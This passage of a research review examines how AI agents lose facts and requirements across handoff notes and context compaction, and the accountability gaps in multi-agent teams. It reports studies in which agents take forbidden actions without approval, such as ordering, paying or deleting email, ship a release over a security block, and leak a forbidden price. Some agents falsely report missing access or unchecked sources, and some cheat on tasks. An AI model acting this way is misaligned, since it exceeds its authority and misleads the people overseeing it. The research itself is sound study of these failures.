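| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 39% |

The notes helped, since every chain did much better than agents with no information, but the chains learned more slowly than the single agent. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life, and for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about as well as it did in around its third.

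How much was lost depended on how hard the world was for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) on the 13 worlds it could solve alone within two lives, 0.62 on the 20 it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 on the 23 it solved later or never. Weaker models lost most on worlds the strongest models found easy, and relatively little on the hardest worlds, where they had learned little to pass on. A better model will therefore probably stop losing facts on today's tasks and start losing them on harder ones.

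To find where the loss arises, Liu ran all four sequences with three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Share recovered by reading the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

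Replacing the agent caused no detectable drop in performance when the new agent had the full record. GPT-6 Astra's new agents did slightly better than the ones they replaced, perhaps partly because they didn't inherit the earlier agents' wrong guesses.

For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from repeated compression. When the writer could read the full record, their chains recovered 82% and 70% of the loss, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%. Liu attributes this smaller recovery to a weaker model also being worse at summarising a long record.

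The 82% is slightly inflated. The total for GPT-6 Astra is small partly because its new agents outscored the single agent, and repeated compression accounts for 60% of the 1.80 marks it lost to compression of either kind. The choice of worlds probably inflated the result too, because Liu picked the ten where each chain had done worst compared with the single agent, and some of those chains will have done badly by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's result avoids this problem because it covers all 56 worlds. Reading the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost there, or about 61%.

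### Better instructions did not help

Liu also tested whether different instructions would improve ordinary relay notes, using GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it did worst. Each row compares a special request with the plain request at the same length.

| Request to the writer | Limit (characters) | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
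| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark which rules were verified and record unexplained observations | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

Access to the record raised the score to 3.47 with 300 characters. The request to revise the inherited note raised it by much less, and none of the other changes raised it. The ledger's failure is the most telling, because its careful structure looks as though it should help. A writer can list under "ruled out" only what it has managed to rule out, and the headings take up space in a short note.

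With the plain request, lengthening the note from 300 to 1,500 characters raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, slightly above its score with a 300-character note and the full record. Liu suggests that a longer note partly replaces the record because it has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. How the loss splits between one compression and repeated compression therefore depends on the 300-character limit, and a chain with longer notes would gain less from the record.

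The notes suggest a failure to discover the facts. A separate model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the largest losses, GPT-6.1 Sol's late relay notes stated 24% of the facts correctly, compared with 47% when the writer could read the record. In those ten worlds, 65% of the text in its ordinary notes described what had happened in a single life, and only 16% stated true rules.

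Liu concludes that an agent "cannot hand over what it has not yet understood". The experiment supports this well, though indirectly. Liu never asked the writers what they knew beyond their notes, so some may have understood a rule and left it out. But the same model, given the same request and limit, wrote much better notes once it could see more evidence, which would be surprising if its main problem were leaving out what it knew.

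### How many facts a chain can hold

Across all the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly recorded 30% of the facts in its relay notes after the first life and about 50% by the fifth, after which the share stopped rising. A fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, and a fact missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time.

The following calculation is the author's own, not Liu's, and shows that these two rates are nearly enough to produce the plateau. If p is the share of facts that one note states correctly, the share in the next note should be

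0.89p + 0.14(1 − p) = 0.14 + 0.75p

Starting from 30%, this gives 36.5%, 41.4%, 45.0% and then 47.8% for the fifth note. It levels off at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11) = 56%, where each new note loses as many facts as it gains. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives this formula for a chain that moves between two states. The calculation treats wrong facts as absent. This makes little difference, because only 6% of the facts in late notes were wrong, and the next writer corrected 16% of wrong facts, close to the 14% of absent facts that were restored.

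The same calculation suggests that dropped facts matter more than Liu's conclusion implies. With the measured rates, the eighth note would state about 53% of the facts. If facts absent from one note appeared in the next twice as often, it would state about 70%. If no note dropped a correct fact, it would state about 76%. The 11% loss per handoff matters this much because it happens seven times in a chain of eight lives.

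Neither improvement would be that large in practice, because the calculation assumes that all facts are equally easy to find. The facts still missing after five lives are probably the hard ones, which may be why the notes stopped at 50% instead of climbing towards 56%. Some of the apparent losses may also be grading errors, since two models that graded the same notes disagreed on about 9% of their judgements.

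### How far the result extends

Liu's worlds are synthetic and small, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering or other real work. The notes are also very short, whereas the coding agents in KC and Budathoki's takeover experiment started from prompts of about 10,000 characters when they received a written note. All six models come from two providers, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and only three were tested in all four kinds of sequence. Liu has not released the code, so other researchers can't simply rerun the experiment.

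In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in agents that write down lessons from past tasks and update them as they go. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without any memory. It still solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6% by the tenth round.

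Zhang and colleagues then took the updating process apart, using a larger stream of puzzles:

| How the agent keeps its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its earlier lessons as it goes | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, but can see the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

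Replacing raw records with lessons that the agent writes without seeing earlier lessons lowers the score by 6.6 points. Letting it see and rewrite the earlier lessons lowers the score by another 26.8 points, about 80% of the total drop. The tasks differ from Liu's and the percentages aren't directly comparable, but here too the first compression does less damage than the later ones. The problem also occurred with stronger models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory in a general-purpose coding agent, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%.

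Liu recommends keeping the record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, which Liu says "costs storage, not context". That is true for the next agent, but the summary's writer has to read the whole record. Although eight short games fit easily into a context window, months of office work won't. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to compress raw histories because they grow without limit.

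### Why a chain drifts towards what its members expect

Liu connects the loss to the theory of iterated learning, which linguists and psychologists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In the model that Griffiths and Kalish analyse, a learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them and generates new data for the next learner. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the data with a prior, which is how likely the learner considered each hypothesis before seeing the data.

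If each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the data, the original data stop mattering after enough generations. The chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, which is how plausible such learners find it before seeing any data. Giving each learner more data doesn't change this end point. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the amount and accuracy of the data also affect the outcome, but the prior still has a strong influence.

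This suggests that unusual facts are the most likely to be lost when all the agents in a chain run the same model. A model would probably predict that a large purchase needs approval, so a later agent might restore that requirement even if a note left it out. But the agent would have no basis for predicting that a particular supplier is barred.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Liu's relay, because each agent also plays its own life and sees fresh evidence. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models a closer case, in which simulated learners pass on limited messages and also make their own observations. Its chains outperformed first-generation learners even when the messages could carry very little information. Liu's relays also kept improving on average up to the eighth life, though more slowly than a single agent.

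Researchers had already disputed whether a chain has to pass on conclusions at all. According to Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Beppu and Griffiths claimed in 2009 that knowledge can build up over generations only if learners communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson agrees that this speeds up the process but denies that it is necessary, since if it were, people could never have acquired the ability to communicate beliefs. Liu's results fit Bryson's view, because agents that received only the raw record, without anyone's conclusions, learned as well as the agent that had kept its own memory.

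### Chains of people

Liu modelled the relay on an experiment with people, who did much better. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues arranged 80 participants into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then left a message for the next player. Each player's pay depended partly on how well the next player did. The first players completed almost 20 levels over the ten games, and each generation completed about one and a half more levels than the one before.

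Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average individual in roughly the same number of lives. The chains did so even though each new player had to start from the first level, while individuals could continue from the last level they had reached.

People may be better than models at writing these messages, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Tessler and colleagues' players had two lives before they wrote anything, and later players met the same levels, so a message could describe a route as well as a rule. The text box already contained the inherited message, which players could edit freely. About 80% of their edits were additions, and the median message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did badly tended to change little, so a good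 message could reach the next player mostly unchanged, and that player often did better.

The individuals also came from an earlier study with different recruitment and pay, so the close match is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. Tessler and colleagues warn that chains whose players start from an empty text box might not accumulate knowledge in the same way. Liu's test of revised notes suggests that editing alone doesn't explain the difference, at least for GPT-6.1 Sol. People haven't yet played Liu's worlds, although Liu has built a graphical version that would let them.

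### Repeated retelling

When the task is only to pass on a text, any loss must be an omission or a distortion. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate short English documents into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion.

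The damage depended heavily on the language and the model's settings. Translation through French did far less harm than translation through Thai. When Mohamed and colleagues reduced the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, accuracy on the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Without randomness, a model that repeatedly rephrases a sentence soon enters a short loop, such as switching between "we begin with a prologue" and "we start with a prologue". With randomness, it usually keeps producing new versions for much longer, and each one may change the meaning.

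Instructions also affect how much a text changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps and found that texts drifted towards a tone, difficulty and length typical of each model. This drift was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase without changing the meaning, and strongest when it was to continue the text. Mohamed and colleagues' translations kept more facts when the prompt was stricter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents retold a message, and meaning drifted significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate.

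This is compatible with Liu's finding that better instructions barely help, because the writers have different information. An agent that retells a news story has every fact in front of it and can keep them all if it takes care. In Liu's relay, the writer often lacks the evidence it needs. An instruction to copy the conditions of the laptop order exactly may therefore preserve the price limit and the barred supplier, but it will not reveal how the other supplier sets its prices.

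Care may not prevent errors over many steps, even when a model has the full text. Mohamed and colleagues used small models with seven to nine billion parameters, but larger models have a similar problem on a more realistic task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to professional documents in 52 fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. Larger documents and longer series of edits made the damage worse, and giving the models tools did not reduce it. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the edited documents marked them.

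## Requirements that stay in the text but stop binding

A handoff note can distort a requirement by mentioning it but treating it as if it weren't binding. In the laptop purchase, the planner might tell the buyer that finance approval is missing but call it a formality that can come later, so the buyer orders without waiting.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish *semantic availability* from *operational preservation*. Information is semantically available if the receiver can still find it in the note, and operationally preserved if it still restricts what the receiver may do. In the planner's note, the missing approval is available but no longer stops the order. Someone who checked only whether the missing approval was mentioned would pass the note.

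### What makes a requirement binding

Sun and colleagues describe a binding requirement, which they call a blocker, by four parts:

| Part | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|
| Stop status | The buyer must not order yet |
| Unmet condition | Finance has not approved the spending |
| Responsible authority | The finance department |
| Permitted fallback | Ask finance and hold the order |

The planner's note keeps the unmet condition, reverses the stop status and leaves out the fallback.

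In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term **constraint drift** for the wider problem of safety constraints losing force as agents summarise, delegate and use tools. On their definition, a constraint has force if the agent has it at hand when it acts, it is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, someone can check the action's effects against it, and the record later shows why the action was permissible. In one of their examples, a coding agent's instruction not to delete anything outside the login module turns into "clean up irrelevant files". Their paper mainly argues for the concept, while Sun and colleagues measured what happens to a requirement at one handoff.

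### Five ways to weaken a requirement

Each task in Sun and colleagues' study is an office request with one unmet condition, such as a request to share a document outside the company before the security team has approved it. A reviewer agent reads everything and identifies the requirement. A sender then writes a handoff note, and a receiver chooses an action from a list. The receiver sees the note and the goal but not the underlying policy. Its instructions are to treat the note as authoritative, use a fallback if the note contains an explicit blocker, and proceed if it contains only caveats.

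The main experiment has 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the requirement correctly in every run, so a failure to notice it can't explain what happened later. Sun and colleagues varied how the sender wrote the note. The table gives the strongest version of each change, with wording invented for this report to fit the laptop purchase.

| Change | How the laptop note might read | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action taken |
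|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | "Order 40 laptops, check approvals as needed" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorption into a plan | "Order on Friday as planned and confirm approval along the way" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence on a low-risk reading | "Everyone agrees that this is a routine purchase" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferral to another owner | "Whoever places the order can sort out approval" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
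| Past exception as precedent | "Last year's order went out before approval" | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Controls, with the requirement passed on intact | "Do not order until finance approves" | 0% | 0% |

The 97.2% of notes counted as "weakened" under repeated compression includes notes that dropped a requirement as well as notes that played it down. Of all the notes, 73.6% had lost or blurred the unmet condition itself. Subtracting that from 97.2% leaves at least about 24% that still stated the condition but no longer made it binding. The same subtraction gives at least about 25% for absorption into a plan and 39% for convergence on a low-risk reading. This kind of weakening is therefore common in the experiment, but occurs at lower rates than the headline figures.

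Repeated compression weakened more requirements than deferral did, but receivers took the forbidden action about half as often after compression. Perhaps a note that leaves approval to someone else gives the receiver a reason to go ahead, while a very short note only leaves it with less information.

Sun and colleagues checked their labels with five other models, which judged 240 notes without knowing how the sender had produced them. A majority judged that the requirement had stopped binding in 1.6% of the notes meant to preserve it and in 90.4% of the rest. The panel agreed with the original labels much less often (65%) on whether a note still named the responsible authority.

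### Repairing the note or warning the receiver

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two receiver set-ups. With the notes unchanged, the receivers recognised the requirement in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. After Sun and colleagues inserted all four parts, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

In a separate test with freshly written notes, they added one part at a time:

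| Part added to the note | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Permitted fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence for the distinction between availability and force. Stating the unmet condition barely changed what the receivers did, but a label marking it as a reason to stop was enough by itself to change their behavior.

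The label worked partly because the receivers' instructions already called for a fallback when a blocker was explicit. The label also wasn't essential. When Sun and colleagues restored the other three parts without it, receivers took the forbidden action in only 7.0% of runs, although they recognised the requirement in just 40.6%. The rate of forbidden actions was probably low largely because that version still named the action and recommended the fallback.

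Another remedy changes the receiving agent's instructions and leaves the note as it is. Telling the receiver to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter versions of the instruction cut them to zero. However, 95.3% of the notes were still damaged.

A good final action can therefore hide a bad handoff, just as a planner that always asks finance hides the researcher's omission. People may notice the fault only when another agent uses the same note to book a delivery, or when the company replaces the careful agent with a cheaper model that doesn't check.

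### What the experiment built in

The tasks are synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The "repeated" compression took place in a single model response, which contained an imagined series of stages and then the final note, rather than in a real chain of agents. The table's rows on plans and low-risk readings were produced the same way. Liu's relays are better evidence about long chains because each agent worked from the previous agent's note, but they tested facts, not prohibitions.

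Sun and colleagues also supplied the pressure themselves, as a deadline, a consensus or a precedent, so their rates measure how readily models give way to such pressure, not how often it arises in ordinary work. Pressure to agree may not be necessary, however. In a smaller comparison with 48 runs per version, a summary with one simulated step weakened 25% of requirements and led to no forbidden actions. A summary with two steps weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs. Neither summary included a consensus in favour of delivery, which only the longer versions added.

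Models differed widely in how often they took the forbidden action. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on did so in 58.3% of its runs, while GPT-5.4-mini never did, even though 22.7% of the requirements in its runs had weakened.

### Delegation between real agents

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether working teams of agents follow requirements. Each of its 600 office tasks reserves some actions for the user. For example, the agents may check and prepare payments to suppliers but must not issue any before the user approves. The agents have the tools to prepare and issue payments, and nobody tries to trick them.

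Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, teams of equals in 0.7%, and teams with supervisors who delegated to workers in 11.7%, although the supervised teams also completed more of the work. For supervised teams, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who restate the user's request before it reaches the agents with the tools, but their data only partly support that explanation. A judge model read each run and marked whether the requirement had weakened or disappeared by the time it reached the acting agent. In three-level teams of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing requirement in only 1.3%. The judge caught 83% of the cases that people had marked, so it missed far too few to explain the difference.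 Most of these agents seem to have received the requirement and acted against it.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its teams damaged the requirement in 44.7% of runs, nearly always at the first handoff, but its teams with supervisors took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. Xu and colleagues then kept Sol as the lead agent and gave the work to GPT-5.4 Nano, a much weaker model. These mixed teams took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with an average of 9.4% for all-Nano teams of the same kinds. Sol's caution when receiving work had hidden how poor its handoffs were.

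Comparing each action with the user's original request reduced reserved actions in every model configuration and changed the share of completed tasks by at most 4.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also tried passing down the chain a list of permissions that each agent could narrow but not widen. This prevented every reserved action, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required.

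### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

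Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced this to 13 sessions, so here too an agent can have an instruction available and still not always follow it. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, and repeating the instruction does not undo such a change.

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models never broke a rule that was in full view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one deliberately severe compaction. Three judge models checked 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. The summary mattered more than the agent that read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Putting the rule back after every compaction reduced violations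 to zero.

The losses fell mainly on rules that a model wouldn't expect. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data. A model that has lost a general norm can still follow it because it learned the norm in training. Familiar facts have the same advantage in a chain of notes.

How often summaries drop instructions depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted one instruction into about 100,000 tokens of other material, much of it stitched together from separate conversations, and the summaries kept it 17% of the time on average. Summaries kept instructions that occurred naturally in programming tasks only a little more often, at most 28.6% of the time with any method. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined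 44 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 81% of the users' instructions survived the next compaction. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, though it comes from a small sample and one product.

In those sessions, the summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover what it is building from its files, while a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. In the laptop purchase, the draft order would still show the number and price, but not that the buyer has to wait for finance.

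The losses also add up. On long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The agents' scores mostly changed little, so a company that tracked only finished work would not have noticed the missing rules.

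Agents can break rules that are still in their context. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in view. Compliance with a prohibition can also fall over a long conversation, even when nothing has been summarized. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 20% at the twenty-fifth, while the model kept doing nearly everything it had been told to do. Most of the other prohibitions held up much better.

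*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, suggests that the loss comes from rewriting a history rather than shortening it. Part of its evidence is that agents solved as many programming problems when placeholders replaced old tool results as when a model summarised the history. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

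### Summaries that add force

A summary can also give a statement more force than it had. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that condense past conversations into lasting memories. If a third party mentions that the user lives in Seattle, the agent may store this as though the user had said it, and later change the user's profile without asking. Statements gained authority when stored in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory method, and the remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the claims. When the system kept a label showing each memory's authority, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

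Invented approvals seem to be rarer in handoff notes. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small models and confirmed an unsupported approval in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Many of these occurred after someone changed their mind. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents with the full history took none. In a later set, the same edit reduced them only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, and agents with the full history took 4.

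Conclusions can change status the same way permissions do. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) replayed one programming session from just before a compaction, when the agent had settled on an approach but had not yet built it. The agent kept to that approach in all 15 runs without compaction, but in 13 of 35 after an ordinary summary. The summaries had restated the agent's open investigation as a mostly negative finding, and some agents later defended that finding as their own.

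## Accountability gaps between agents

A handoff note that leaves finance approval to "whoever places the order" states the requirement but gives nobody the job of meeting it. Suppose the buyer reads such a note and orders the 40 laptops, and finance then refuses to pay. The question of who was responsible has no single answer, because "responsible" has several meanings that apply to different people and agents.

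### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, who has role responsibility for the ship because looking after it is his job, and causal responsibility for its loss if he caused the wreck. Capacity is the ability to understand and control what one does, and it determines whether someone can be responsible at all.

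For handoffs it helps to keep role, cause and liability and to add authority and accountability:

| Notion | Meaning | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An act or omission contributed to the outcome | The researcher left out the requirement, and the buyer placed the order |
| Duty | Someone has to get a task done | The planner had to ask finance for approval |
| Authority | Someone may take an action | Only finance could approve the spending, and the buyer could order only after that |
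| Accountability | Someone has to answer for the result | The purchasing manager |
| Legal liability | The law can make someone pay or impose a penalty | The company, if the supplier can enforce the order |

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. So a company that makes the purchasing manager accountable also has to settle what the manager answers for, to whom, and under what circumstances. For example, the manager might answer to the finance director for every order over 10,000 euros, and could lose the right to automate purchases.

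The manager can be accountable without having caused anything. Cooper and colleagues point out that an organisation may hold someone accountable because of their position, or because they can explain what happened or pay for the damage.

Liability is narrower than responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse the two, and that asking only who must pay compensation overlooks much else. The company could pay the supplier's invoice the same day without anyone ever explaining why the order went out.

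### Four gaps in one purchase

An accountability gap exists when nobody owns a task or nobody can identify the person who must answer for an action. The laptop purchase could have at least four such gaps.

A task can go undone if it arises after every agent has finished its own work. Suppose a planner agent hands an order for laptops to a buyer agent, which places the order. Two days later the supplier writes that ten of the laptops are out of stock and asks whether to send another model. The planner's job ended at the handoff and the buyer's ended when it placed the order, so no agent has the task of replying.

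**Two agents can own the same work.** The buyer places the order but stalls before reporting back. The program that runs the pipeline treats the buyer as failed and starts a second one with the same note. The second buyer is also responsible for placing the order, so it orders again, and the company receives 80 laptops.

A check can be missed when each agent assumes another has made it. Suppose a barred supplier now trades under a new name. The researcher lists it and leaves the screening to the planner. The planner assumes that the researcher listed only permitted firms, and writes "supplier approved" in its note. This can happen even when one agent is assigned the check. Here the buyer is responsible for checking the supplier before ordering, but it takes the planner's note as proof that the check is done. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger, conformity bias, in which agents reinforce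 one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

**Nobody can trace the action to an instruction.** The order includes a three-year support contract. The planner's note lists the contract as a requirement, but no earlier note mentions it, and the system has since compacted the planner's history. Failure attribution might find the step where the contract first appeared, but not whether anyone had asked for it. The planner may have made it up, or the office manager may have requested it in an unlogged chat, in which case the company can't prove that someone authorised it.

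### Agents that work for different principals

One company runs all four laptop agents, so an investigator could in principle open every log. When the buyer's agent works for one firm and the seller's for another, neither firm can open both agents' logs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, examines this situation. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent an isolated environment, private documents and tools, and instructions from its own principal. Each agent had a directory of the others and could reach them only by message. Usually one lead agent filed the finished work.

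The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal memos, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. In 374 of the scenarios the principals' interests were aligned, so conflicts of interest can't explain the failures there. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 failure modes from the logs. They labelled the runs largely automatically and designed the scenarios to expose faults, so the study is good evidence that these failures occur but not of how common they are.

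Several of the failure modes are accountability gaps. When agents delegated a task, they often dropped, narrowed or widened a limit the principal had set, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. The receiving agent could then follow its instructions exactly and still do something the principal had not authorized.

Lead agents also filed their work while a request was still unanswered. This happened more often in larger teams, which had more requests open at any moment. In one run, a lead had to compare estimates of market share, and one of its three specialists had an expert's report on the subject. That specialist gave up waiting for a colleague's answer and wrote its own assessment, but its message to the lead did not arrive. It saved the assessment in its own folder, which no other agent could read, and the lead filed without it.

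In another run of the same task, the lead contacted none of the specialists and wrote that the expert's report had not been provided, although a specialist listed in the directory had it all along. In a customer-records task, a coordinator wrote that the marketing agent, among others, had issued no record for the case, but the coordinator had never messaged that agent. Such a report makes another agent appear at fault for work the lead never assigned. An outsider can't tell it from a deliberate lie without logs showing what information each agent had and what it did.

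Lead agents mostly contacted other agents when the task named the documents those agents held. Being listed in the directory was not enough. In 46 runs, a lead agent running in OpenAI's Codex sent no messages and did not mention the agents it could have asked.

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "lineage discontinuity" for a final record that nobody can link clearly to the original permission, the delegations in between and the event that completed the action. The unexplained support contract is an example. The problem is harder to repair when the agents act for separate principals, because each principal holds only its own part of the chain.

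### Claims that no agent checked

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid a calculation.

One task was to find out who had won the 2026 World Cup, and in some runs only one agent could reach the web. In one such run, that agent's browsing tool failed twice. The agent never tried the command line, which worked for another agent in the same position, and told its colleague that it had no access. The team scored zero. False reports like this tended to spread until the whole team agreed that nobody could get online and stopped trying.

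The design partly explains the absence of checks, since a receiver can't open a document in another agent's private files. But it could have asked for the exact passage or questioned a third agent. The automated labelling may also have missed a few checks. Even when all its colleagues had web access, though, one coordinator filed its answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without fetching any of the four.

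Agents did check when the scenario assigned that job to one of them. In a software release, one agent had to compare a submitted model's outputs with a reference, and it rejected the first version because the outputs didn't match.

A check achieves little, however, if the agent that makes it cannot enforce the result. In another release, a security agent asked whether a known malicious package was present. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, refused to hand over the list of packages. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, but nothing bound the release agent to that decision, and it shipped the release anyway.

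### What a team score hides

That release scored 0.88 out of 1. The market-share memo that went out without the specialist's assessment scored 0.95. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent told the buyer's agent the lowest price the seller would accept, which the seller had expressly forbidden, and the run received a perfect score.

These scores measure the finished product, and mostly the lead agent's part in it. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the lead, scores on the legal tasks changed. When they kept the lead and replaced the specialists, results got better about as often as they got worse. Longer documents also scored higher, whatever the other agents had done. These scores can't support accountability because they don't show which agent served its principal badly. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately, against its own principal's instructions.

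### The problem of many hands

Tracing an action to an agent still leaves the question of which person answers for it, and several people usually had a part in setting the agent up. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson was writing about governments, but the argument applies to any large organisation. It runs roughly as follows:

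1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision in many different ways.
3. Few of them, if any, knowingly and freely caused the whole outcome.
4. It is therefore hard to hold any one of them responsible for it.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which she later revisited with Cooper and colleagues. On her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. With computers, the most visible cause of an accident is often far removed from the decisive choice. No one person is in charge of every decision when a company builds software. Different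 groups write different parts, the finished program relies on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault, so probably nobody will step forward.

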